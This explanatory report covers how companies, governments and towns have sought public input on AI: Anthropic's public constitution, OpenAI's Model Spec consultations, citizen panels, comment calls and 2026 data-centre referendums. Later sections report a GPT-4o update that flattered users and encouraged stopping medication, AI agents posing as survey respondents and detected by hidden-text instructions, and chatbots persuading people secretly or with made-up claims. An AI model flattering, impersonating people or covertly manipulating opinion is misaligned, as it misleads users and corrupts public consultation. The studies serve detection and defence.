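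*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with friends or family, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, which is doubtful because only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. A deliberative poll would have briefed the people screened out instead of excluding them.

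The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

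Moderators reduced the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. But whether an AI should report its users is also a serious policy question, and the participants' views on it did not count.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

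$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

The score for statement $s$ is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other group that does. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. A statement that everyone in the larger group and 58% of the smaller group support also has 86% support overall, but scores only 0.58.

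The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the first statement in the example would have qualified but not the second. They acknowledge that a different cut-off would have been equally defensible. They then merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

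*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI, but cautions that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring system reduces this problem only for minorities that the software identifies as a group. A statement that 5% of each group rejected and everyone else accepted would still score about 0.9 and go into the constitution.

### What the public's model did differently

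Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making responses accessible, including to people with disabilities. Its principles also described what the model should do more often than what it should avoid.

The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the difference was especially large for disability. Human raters found the models equally helpful and Anthropic's slightly more harmless. (A table in the paper labels this score "harmfulness", but the text treats it as harmlessness.) The gap of 22 points on the Elo scale means that raters would prefer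 Anthropic's model in about 53% of comparisons. This gap was only just statistically significant.

The public's model was more willing to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer. The public's model refused political questions more often, so its answers matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well. People can reasonably want a chatbot to keep out of politics while having strong political views themselves, so the weaker match is not a failure.

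Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also did not ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict, and left such cases to the model. Most difficult decisions involve such conflicts. For example, nearly everyone wants an assistant to be both helpful and safe, but people may disagree about how much help it should give someone who asks about poisons.

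Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public's, but it later added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution that explains Claude's values in detail instead of listing principles, which makes the influence of any single public suggestion harder to trace.

### Meta and Stanford's forums

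In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll on generative AI, called a Community Forum, with James Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Unlike Anthropic's participants, they discussed the issues before giving their final answers. Most accepted that a chatbot could remember past conversations or seem human, as long as users knew.

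In 2025 the laboratory worked with several companies, including Meta and Cohere, to organise a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. When several companies sponsor a forum together, it is harder for one of them to pick only convenient questions, although companies in the same industry may find the same questions inconvenient. The results of these forums did not bind the companies.

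### OpenAI compares the public with its rulebook

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before releasing the February 2025 version (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). A larger effort to test the document against public opinion followed that August.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, gave their reasons and wrote criteria for judging the responses. They did not read the Model Spec.

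OpenAI then had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, as one of its caveats suggests, random rankings would have agreed about half the time. The model had also learned from data on human preferences, which OpenAI concedes probably influenced how it read the Spec, so it might have agreed with people fairly often even without the Spec. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would have helped to show how much of the agreement came from OpenAI's rules.

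OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' reasons supported them. The researcher picked up nuances that the automated method missed, such as what participants wanted when a user hinted at suicide. But a researcher cannot read every response if the number of participants grows from a thousand to a million.

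OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest "based on principle or feasibility". It warned that it was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, which include the limits users cannot override. It never showed participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised them as their own.

### The revision of October 2026

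According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), many changes to the Spec came from public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". OpenAI also says that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of staff approves the final text.

In the next major revision, on 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. There is no sign that it consulted the public on these values first. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the announcement in detail and mentions no survey or panel. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI was asking people where they disagreed with the new balance, but it had already published the revision.

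Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, so changes that OpenAI had adopted earlier may well have survived. But he also found some real differences. OpenAI removed guidance telling the model to love humanity and be curious. It also moved the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from a level that users cannot override to one that they can. Ordinary people could have had useful opinions on both changes.

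One experiment did ask people about AI safety itself. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, had 746 people help divide a budget among safety priorities. Each person tried three methods: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an AI agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they rated the agents fairer than the single AI.

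The budgets were an experimental task, so the participants had no control over Google's spending. The researchers suggest that agents could one day represent people in decisions that depend on a company's confidential information. This would remove one practical obstacle to consulting people about an unreleased model. However, people could not check what the company had told their agents, so they would have to trust the company they were supposed to oversee.

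### How the exercises do on the five tests

| Exercise | Participants | Who set the questions | What happened to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | At least 500 required per team | OpenAI suggested a list, and teams could add their own | OpenAI formed a team to continue the work |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Researchers chose the topic, and participants added statements | A research model, and one principle for Claude 3 |
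| Meta forum, 2023 | 1,545 people from four countries | Meta and Stanford | Advice to Meta |
| OpenAI collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI chose the prompts | OpenAI adopted some changes to its Model Spec |
| Google DeepMind study, 2026 | 746 people | Researchers | Research findings only |

Nobody had a right to take part in any of these exercises. Unlike ICANN's and Facebook's voters, participants had to be invited or respond to a recruiter. The companies did not limit participation to customers, which is sensible because AI also affects people who do not use it. But Anthropic's filter excluded people who had never heard of AI, although they may lose their jobs to it as easily as anyone else.

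Verifying participants' identities was less of a problem than in an open vote. Anthropic relied on a survey company's records, and OpenAI asked grant applicants how they would deal with fake accounts. People also had little to gain by cheating, because the results were only advisory.

OpenAI's 2025 sample of a thousand people was too small to show how opinion differs across 19 countries. It had on average about 37 people in each country outside the United States, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The United States has about 4% of the world's population but supplied a third of the participants. People who could not read English could not take part.

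Outside groups could not easily pack these exercises with supporters, but the sponsoring companies had much more influence over them. In 2025 OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the responses, used its own model to interpret its rules, and decided which proposals to accept. It disclosed most of this, but disclosure did not give anyone else control over the process. Participants in Anthropic's exercise had more freedom because they could propose rules the researchers had not thought of.

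The exercises are weakest in their effect, because none of them required a company to adopt the result in the models it sold. Anthropic's experiment came closest, because the researchers followed a procedure to turn the public's votes into training rules. But the company itself chose to train that model, and it remained free to keep using its own constitution for Claude.

The exercises dealt with how a model should behave once a company had chosen to build it. None asked participants whether a company should train, release or pause a model. The public had never been offered a decision like the training delay that Anthropic revealed in November 2026.

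### Consultation for show

Critics use the term "participation washing" for consultation that appears to give people influence but doesn't. OpenAI listed it among the dangers when it launched the grants. The record gives the charge some support, since the companies asked about matters on which they could concede without much loss, and OpenAI was least willing to change its most important rules.

A company can also take credit for adopting changes it was going to make anyway. Pfeffer's test for climate assemblies is to consider what would have happened without them. This test would be worth applying to the Model Spec, because OpenAI's reviewers weighed the public's preferences alongside changes that were already planned.

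*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on democratic AI concentrates on developing models and neglects what happens after release. Democratic consent has to continue for as long as somebody governs, so people need a way to withdraw it, which even a well-designed survey about how a chatbot should behave does not give them.

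Their main example is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. Users complained on social media that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Without being invited to, the public had influenced OpenAI's choice of which model to offer, which none of the formal exercises had allowed it to do.

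Complaints on social media are an unreliable check because they work best when a fault is easy to turn into a popular post. Dai and colleagues contrast the flattery with Reddit reports of people who had developed severe delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. Those reports led to no comparable public action. Dai and colleagues propose permanent systems that collect users' reports, look for patterns and trigger action. The people who file reports would be self-selected, like ICANN's voters, but this matters less for finding faults, since a true report of a dangerous response is useful whoever sends it. If the company runs the system, however, it can still ignore the findings.

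OpenAI presented its grants as a first step, meant to complement government regulation rather than replace it. That defense was fair in 2023 but is less persuasive more than three years later, now that the company appears to have chosen the five values behind its Model Spec without asking the public first.

OpenAI also argues that its reviewers must consider risks that participants cannot see. A person who ranks four responses to one political question may not consider that a campaign could use the same model to write millions of targeted messages. This is a good reason not to adopt every preference in a survey, but also a reason to give participants more information and time, as a deliberative poll does. OpenAI agrees that future exercises need more deliberation.

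Anthropic says its method increases representation, accountability and transparency. The claim about transparency is convincing, because the researchers published the participants' votes and the code that turned them into a constitution, so outsiders can check the work. Huang and colleagues also argue that people may accept rules they dislike if the process was fair, and that every participant had an equal chance to speak and vote. But the process ended with a research model. Nobody outside Anthropic had the power to object when the company left the public's rules out of its products, and accountability would require that power.

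The word "constitution" may lead people to expect more than Anthropic's document provides. A national constitution limits the people in power, who usually cannot change it alone, whereas Anthropic can rewrite Claude's whenever it likes. *Examining Constitutional AI*, by Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, discusses what the name implies when a company uses it for its own document, and recommends that Anthropic cite human rights law.

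At least some of this work seems sincere. The raw data was published, and OpenAI listed doubts about the legitimacy of its own work among the limitations. It also explained why it had rejected some of the proposals, although, unlike East Belgium's parliament, it was not required to.

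## Public deliberation and voting on AI outside the companies

A government that asks the public about AI can turn the answer into law that applies to every company, while OpenAI and Anthropic could only change their own products. But most governments that have asked for opinions on AI have not promised to act on them, and votes about buildings have had the clearest effect.

### Panels on AI

In the spring of 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, it brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss how Europe should handle AI. Their report combined hopes for the technology with calls for public education and independent checks. However, EU negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, two months before the panel first met, so its members could still influence how governments carried out the law but not its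 content.

Britain's People's Panel on AI was smaller. Connected by Data, a campaign group, recruited its 11 members by lottery to follow the public events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Their seven recommendations included a global body to govern AI, with citizens taking part, and help for workers whose jobs change. Eleven people can't represent a country, since even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. The panel is better evidence that ordinary people can gain a working understanding of AI in a few days. The government had not commissioned the panel and had no obligation to reply to it.

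Taiwan's panel came closer to a decision. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted about 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to ask about online fraud and fakes, many of them made with AI, and to invite people to discuss remedies. A balanced group of 447 met online. Most wanted platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and to bear some liability for scams. In July parliament passed an anti-fraud law that imposed similar duties. None of the other panels got such a clear official response. The panel may not have caused the law, because scam advertisements were already a serious political problem. The law also put the burden on platforms that carry the advertisements, not on the companies whose models can produce the fakes.

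Since 2024 the Collective Intelligence Project, which had worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, has surveyed about 1,000 people at a time across dozens of countries in its Global Dialogues. As with the Global Assembly in Glasgow, no authority has to act on the answers. In 2025 the technology office of Washington, D.C., began using an online deliberation platform, according to Anthis and colleagues. A city government can act on what residents tell it, but mainly when it concerns the city's own use of AI.

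### 909 comments from three countries

An open call for comments is cheaper than a panel, and anybody can answer it. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such calls on AI policy. They grouped the respondents, looked at how each government publicised its call and what background material it offered, and searched the official documents for signs that the comments had made a difference.

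| Country | Subject | Open for comment | Comments | Largest group | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Responsible AI | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510 | Individuals (36% of the 447 published) | An interim response in January 2024 |
| United States | Openly released AI models | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | Individuals (74%) | A report in July 2024 |
| Colombia | A national AI roadmap | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | Academics (58%) | The final roadmap on 12 February |

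That is roughly one comment for every 50,000 Australians, every 700,000 Colombians and every million Americans. ICANN's election, which critics thought far too small, attracted one internet user in 12,000.

The American call came from NTIA, the agency that had written the plan for ICANN in 1998. It concerned a real frontier AI decision, which was whether the government should restrict the publication of model weights (the numbers that training produces). Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model, and the company can't take it back. NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. It publicised the call through an official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the respondents were insiders, but this is hard to confirm because 241 of the 326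 were individuals, and a third of those were anonymous.

NTIA's report recommended monitoring the risks of open models instead of restricting them straight away. This was largely what the anonymous commenters wanted, as they had strongly favoured open models. But the report did not show how the comments had affected its conclusions, and the agency might have reached the same ones without them. NTIA had no duty to answer the comments because it was only writing a report. When American agencies make binding rules, they must answer significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't.

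Colombia's consultation left little time for comments to influence the roadmap. The science ministry released its draft two days before the call for comments opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry posted the call on social media only five days before the deadline. It published the final roadmap six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. This is possible with 73 replies, but the roadmap did not identify any resulting changes.

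Australia made the most effort. Officials held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables for another 204. At least as many people seem to have attended a meeting as sent a comment, though some may have done both. People may have been keener to respond because an inquiry had just reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The government's interim response matched public concerns to planned measures. One was a temporary group of experts, which worked until September 2024 on designing safeguards for AI.

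Aaronson and Moreno rated all three governments on a scale that runs from informing the public to letting it decide. They found that each had informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but none had been "responsive". That rating seems fair for Colombia and the United States, but it is harsh on Australia, since they also report that its officials explained how comments had led to the expert group.

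A single engineer can spot a flaw in a draft rule, so the low numbers matter less if officials only want information than if a government later cites the consultation as proof of public support.

Aaronson and Moreno recommend advertising calls for comment more widely, with help from celebrities, and holding regular online town halls. This would probably bring in more comments, but it would not make officials answer them. They cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation. Requiring officials to publish their reasons for rejecting the main proposals, as East Belgium's parliament must, would address that doubt more directly.

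### Forty-one votes on data centres

In the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of communities also voted on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven.

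Voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of the 41 votes, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In most of the other 13, they presumably rejected proposals to allow or support data centres. Some of the limits were modest, such as three measures in Maine that only paused construction for six months, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

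| Place | What voters decided | Result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder City, Nevada | Whether to allow data centres on city land in the Eldorado Valley | Nearly 71% against | Yes |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Whether projects over $450 million on one former factory site should need voters' approval | 63% in favour | Yes |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Whether large developments should need extra review | 76% against | Yes |
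| Joliet, Illinois | Whether the council should approve data centres for AI | Nearly 80% against | No |

The Joliet figure comes from a roundup by Miller (2026), *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*.

### Boulder City

Boulder City's charter lists the permitted uses of more than 100,000 acres of desert that the city bought in 1995, and registered voters must approve any other use. They had already approved geothermal energy in 2007 and battery storage in 2022, and the city had to ask them again about data centres. The new question began "Should data center facilities be an approved land use", and named the part of the valley outside a nature reserve, according to the City of Boulder City's *Ballot Question 1 Explanation and Digest*. A yes vote would have allowed the council to lease land for data centres without requiring it to, while a no vote meant that it could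 not.

The city's explanation was not entirely neutral, though it did not win the vote. It mentioned high land values, cooling systems that use no drinking water, and revenue that could pay for public safety and help keep taxes low. Nevada law offsets this by having citizens on each side write arguments for the ballot, as the Boulder City Review's *Residents to vote on two local ballot questions* explains. This is similar to letting opponents write their own part of the briefing for a deliberative poll.

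The same Boulder City voters re-elected a mayor who was open to a data centre, with about 77% of the vote. A council candidate who campaigned mainly on opposing data centres came third in a race for two seats, Heath (2026) reports in *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* A vote for a mayor covers everything the mayor does, and here it would have been a very misleading guide to what people thought about data centres. This weakens the argument that the public already has a say on AI because it elects politicians.

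### Harwood

Harwood was the exception, but its vote was not a simple endorsement of data centres. The measure would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city could approve certain large developments. It would not have affected the data centre Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor opposed the measure, saying it also covered other businesses and would cost too much for a city of Harwood's size.

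Supporters of the measure also complained about the campaign. Michael Swartz, one of its organisers, said that a rewritten ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome, and that he would probably have voted no himself if he had read nothing else. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the local chamber of commerce helped pay for leaflets against the measure. The measure lost by 325 votes to 105, so to change the result the wording would have had to mislead more than 110 people, or about a quarter of the voters, which seems a lot.

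The 430 ballots came from a town of about 819 people, though Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a Fortune article that puts the population at 940. Turnout was therefore between 46% and 52% of all residents, and higher among adults. By comparison, 0.07% of Facebook's users voted in its December 2012 election.

### An electorate that already existed

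None of these towns had to create an electorate, because state election law already settled who could vote and officials had long-established ways to check that each voter was a real resident voting once. Even North Dakota, the only state without voter registration, asks voters for identification that shows where they live. ICANN instead relied on PINs sent by post, which were costly and a weaker check.

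Most voters in the towns had come to the polls to choose members of Congress or a governor, and found the data centre question on the same ballot. David Damore, a political scientist quoted by Heath, had seen no evidence that data centres drove turnout in Nevada. Organisers of a vote on AI could therefore get a much more representative electorate by adding a question to a general election ballot than by holding a separate online vote.

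When a vote was binding, its sponsor could not decide afterwards whether to accept the result. Boulder City's council cannot lease the valley land for a data centre unless voters change their minds. Janesville's measure requires the city to hold another referendum each time a developer proposes a project of more than $450 million on the site. The measure followed a plan for an $8 billion data centre there, according to Ballotpedia (2026), an online encyclopedia of American elections. That plan had collapsed by the time people voted.

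Other votes were only advisory. In August, 87% of voters in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, opposed data centres, but the village's leaders were free to ignore the result, as Schulz (2026) notes in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*. They may find that hard to do because, unlike Facebook's managers, they face the same voters at the next election.

Business groups object that referendums make development unpredictable and could drive away investment in housing and factories as well as data centres. The objection is weak against Janesville's measure, which covers only very large projects on one site. It is stronger in Port Washington, another Wisconsin city, where voters in April approved a similar requirement by 2,710 votes to 1,371. The threshold there for special tax districts, which cities use to subsidise development, is only $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's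 *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). Business groups sued to block that measure, so even a binding vote may have to survive a court case.

### Why the votes stop at the building

Towns can decide these questions because they control land. They issue building permits, lease public property and offer tax breaks. They have no comparable power over what a company trains on its computers or when it releases a model. Even their control over land is incomplete. While Boulder City was preparing its vote, a federal agency approved a separate data centre on federal land inside the city limits. The referendum did not cover that land, so the city had to appeal, and a federal board threw out the approval in October.

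A company that loses a vote on a data centre can also build it elsewhere and offer the same model to the people who voted against it. The residents would avoid the noise and the demand for water, but any risk from the model would be unchanged. A data centre may run hundreds of programs, and its size and electricity use do not show whether one of them is a dangerous model.

Boulder City's voters were the right people to decide about a local building, since they would live next to it. But they have no better claim to decide whether a company should release a model used all over the world than people in Lagos or Manila, who had no vote.

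The results are also weak evidence of what people want from AI models. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* by Mahoney (2026) attributes many of the votes to anger about utility costs and pollution. A voter could reasonably oppose a nearby data centre while using a chatbot every day, or might accept one for the tax revenue despite fearing advanced AI.

If enough places refused, however, the votes could affect models indirectly. Companies need huge numbers of computers to train the most capable models, so a shortage of sites would raise costs and could slow them down. Forty local votes are probably too few to cause a shortage, because Ohio and Illinois each have more than 200 working data centres. Wider restrictions are possible, since 71% of Ohioans in an October poll that Trapnell cites favoured a temporary ban on new construction. But a ban would also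 stop data centres meant for hospital records or online shopping, and AI companies would still choose which models to train on the computers they already had.

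## Forged participants, AI persuasion and AI-assisted deliberation

Votes, surveys and calls for comment all depend on each answer coming from a person. AI can now fill in a whole online form, out-argue a professional campaigner, and speak in a discussion on behalf of an absent person. Forgery and persuasion make public input easier to corrupt, while AI representatives might let far more people take part.

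### Programs that answer surveys

An AI agent can take a survey by itself if it has software that shows it the web page and carries out its clicks and typing. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks (questions meant to catch people who answer without reading), according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys* (2026).

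Westwood showed that AI agents could pose as people in online surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how often this happens. They gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to a range of AI agents, and to between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven online platforms. They then kept the five tests that people nearly always passed and agents often failed. One checks for an inhuman typing rhythm. Another consists of questions that a language model can answer but hardly any person can. Two contain instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people don't see.

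Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, to 41% on a panel drawn from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some people may have failed because they looked up answers or pasted text, so AI may not account for the full 41%. The suspect answers raised the Mechanical Turk panel's average rating of how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average was 2.33 with those answers and 1.22 without them, compared with 0.86 among the people tested in person. A poll could therefore overstate public support for AI because AI completed some of the responses.

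The tests caught every agent that worked without human help and whose designer did not know what the tests were. One expert who did know built an agent that was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1. Zhang and colleagues find this reassuring, since nobody would use such an agent to earn money. But someone rigging a vote could accept that loss to change the result. At $6.23 each, the 66 votes needed to win ICANN's African seat would have cost about $410, and ICANN spent more than $6.23 on each genuine vote.

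Simpler agents are far cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Two cost less than five cents per survey. Three used downloadable models on the researchers' own computer, so the only running cost was electricity. No single check caught all nine agents, but three together would have caught every run. A hidden instruction exposed five agents, a log of pasted text exposed two, and Google's reCAPTCHA exposed the other two. An attacker who learned about the checks could work around them, as Zhang's expert did.

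*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes 270 attempts to have AI agents fill in surveys. Some commercial agents refused on ethical grounds because surveys collect personal opinions. People who run a downloaded model can choose one that does not refuse.

Detection tests also reject some real people, which matters more in elections than in research. A pollster can discard 2.4% of honest answers and lose almost nothing. If ICANN had applied the same tests to its 34,035 voters, and all of them had been genuine, it would have disenfranchised about 800 people because they typed unusually or failed a trick question. An election therefore needs to verify that voters are real before anyone votes.

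### Proving that a participant is one person

ICANN mailed each member a PIN, which tied the member to an address but could not show that two members were different people. Several better methods now exist.

To issue a digital identity, a government checks a person's documents once and gives them a card or an app to use online. Estonians have been able to vote over the internet with a state identity card since 2005. This works well where the population register is complete and voters trust the government to keep it. In a worldwide vote, the organisers would have to trust every government, and a government that wanted more influence could issue documents to people who don't exist. Hundreds of millions of people also have no official identity document.

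A personhood credential proves only that its holder is a real person who has received just one. An issuer, such as a government or a private body, checks the person once. Cryptography then lets the holder show a website that they have a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The website receives a code that stays the same whenever that person returns, so it can refuse a second vote. Other websites receive different codes, so websites can't combine their records to track people.

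Biometric schemes check people's bodies instead of their documents. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises and compares each scan with earlier ones to stop anyone registering twice. This can include people without identity documents, but they have to reach a scanner and be willing to use it. Regulators in several countries, including Kenya and Spain, have ordered the project to stop collecting data. Using World to verify voters would also be awkward in a vote on AI, because Altman runs OpenAI.

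Some organisers, including those of British assemblies, recruit by posting invitations to randomly chosen addresses. Creating a million email accounts would not make a forger any more likely to receive one.

| Method | Whom it may exclude | Who learns what | Selling or lending a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government digital identity | People without papers, and anyone the state refuses to register | The state may learn who took part | Risky, if the same identity opens the seller's bank account |
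| Personhood credential | Anyone the issuer cannot check | Websites learn very little | Easy, if the credential gives access to nothing else of value |
| Biometric scheme | People who can't reach a scanner or who refuse a scan | The operator handles body data that nobody can change after a leak | Possible, if the seller registers and then hands over the account |
| Lottery by post | People without a stable address | Organisers know members' names and addresses | Hard, because a buyer must find the few people with invitations |

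Privacy makes resale harder to detect because, when nobody can link credentials to people, it is hard to notice that one buyer is using 500 of them. Someone who never meant to vote also loses nothing by selling their credential. Checking the voter's face during voting, as AFRINIC did in 2025, stops the buyer from voting without the seller, but the seller can still sit in front of the camera and vote as instructed.

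For a national vote on AI, government identity with the privacy protections of a personhood credential looks like the best combination. For a worldwide vote, none of these methods can include nearly everybody and still keep forgers out. A lottery comes closest, because organisers need to verify only a few hundred people and can do so in person. They would still need a fair way to find those people without a list of the world's population.

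Even a perfect identity check cannot show who composed an answer. Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked", yet *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a small pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open question. This is consistent with Prolific's low failure rate in Zhang's study, because the tests in that study may miss people who only get help with their answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform admitted using AI for open questions, and that the AI-written answers were more alike than the human ones.

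This hardly matters in a vote, since voters may take advice from anyone. It matters more in a call for comments, because officials read the comments for reasons and experiences, and a thousand similar answers may contain only one model's reasons.

### AI against champion debaters

A person who passes every identity check can also cast a vote that an AI talked them into. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people in total, on how well AI persuades. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

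The AI moved people by about 13 or 14 points compared with the control group. To test it against strong human persuaders, the researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They later invited the debaters back to study the AI that had beaten them.

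| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

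In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of these effects wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. When they offered the donation group a new bonus after about four and a half months, they found no remaining effect from the AI or the canvassers. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month. Opinion changes can also fade without AI, as they did after the Dallas deliberative poll, where the opinions participants formed had mostly reverted after ten months.

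### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Hackenburg's participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had a normal chatbot, and a third had a normal chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

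The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, over ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points can't be compared directly with Hackenburg's 13 or 14, which are points on a rating scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make anyone stay for a debate.

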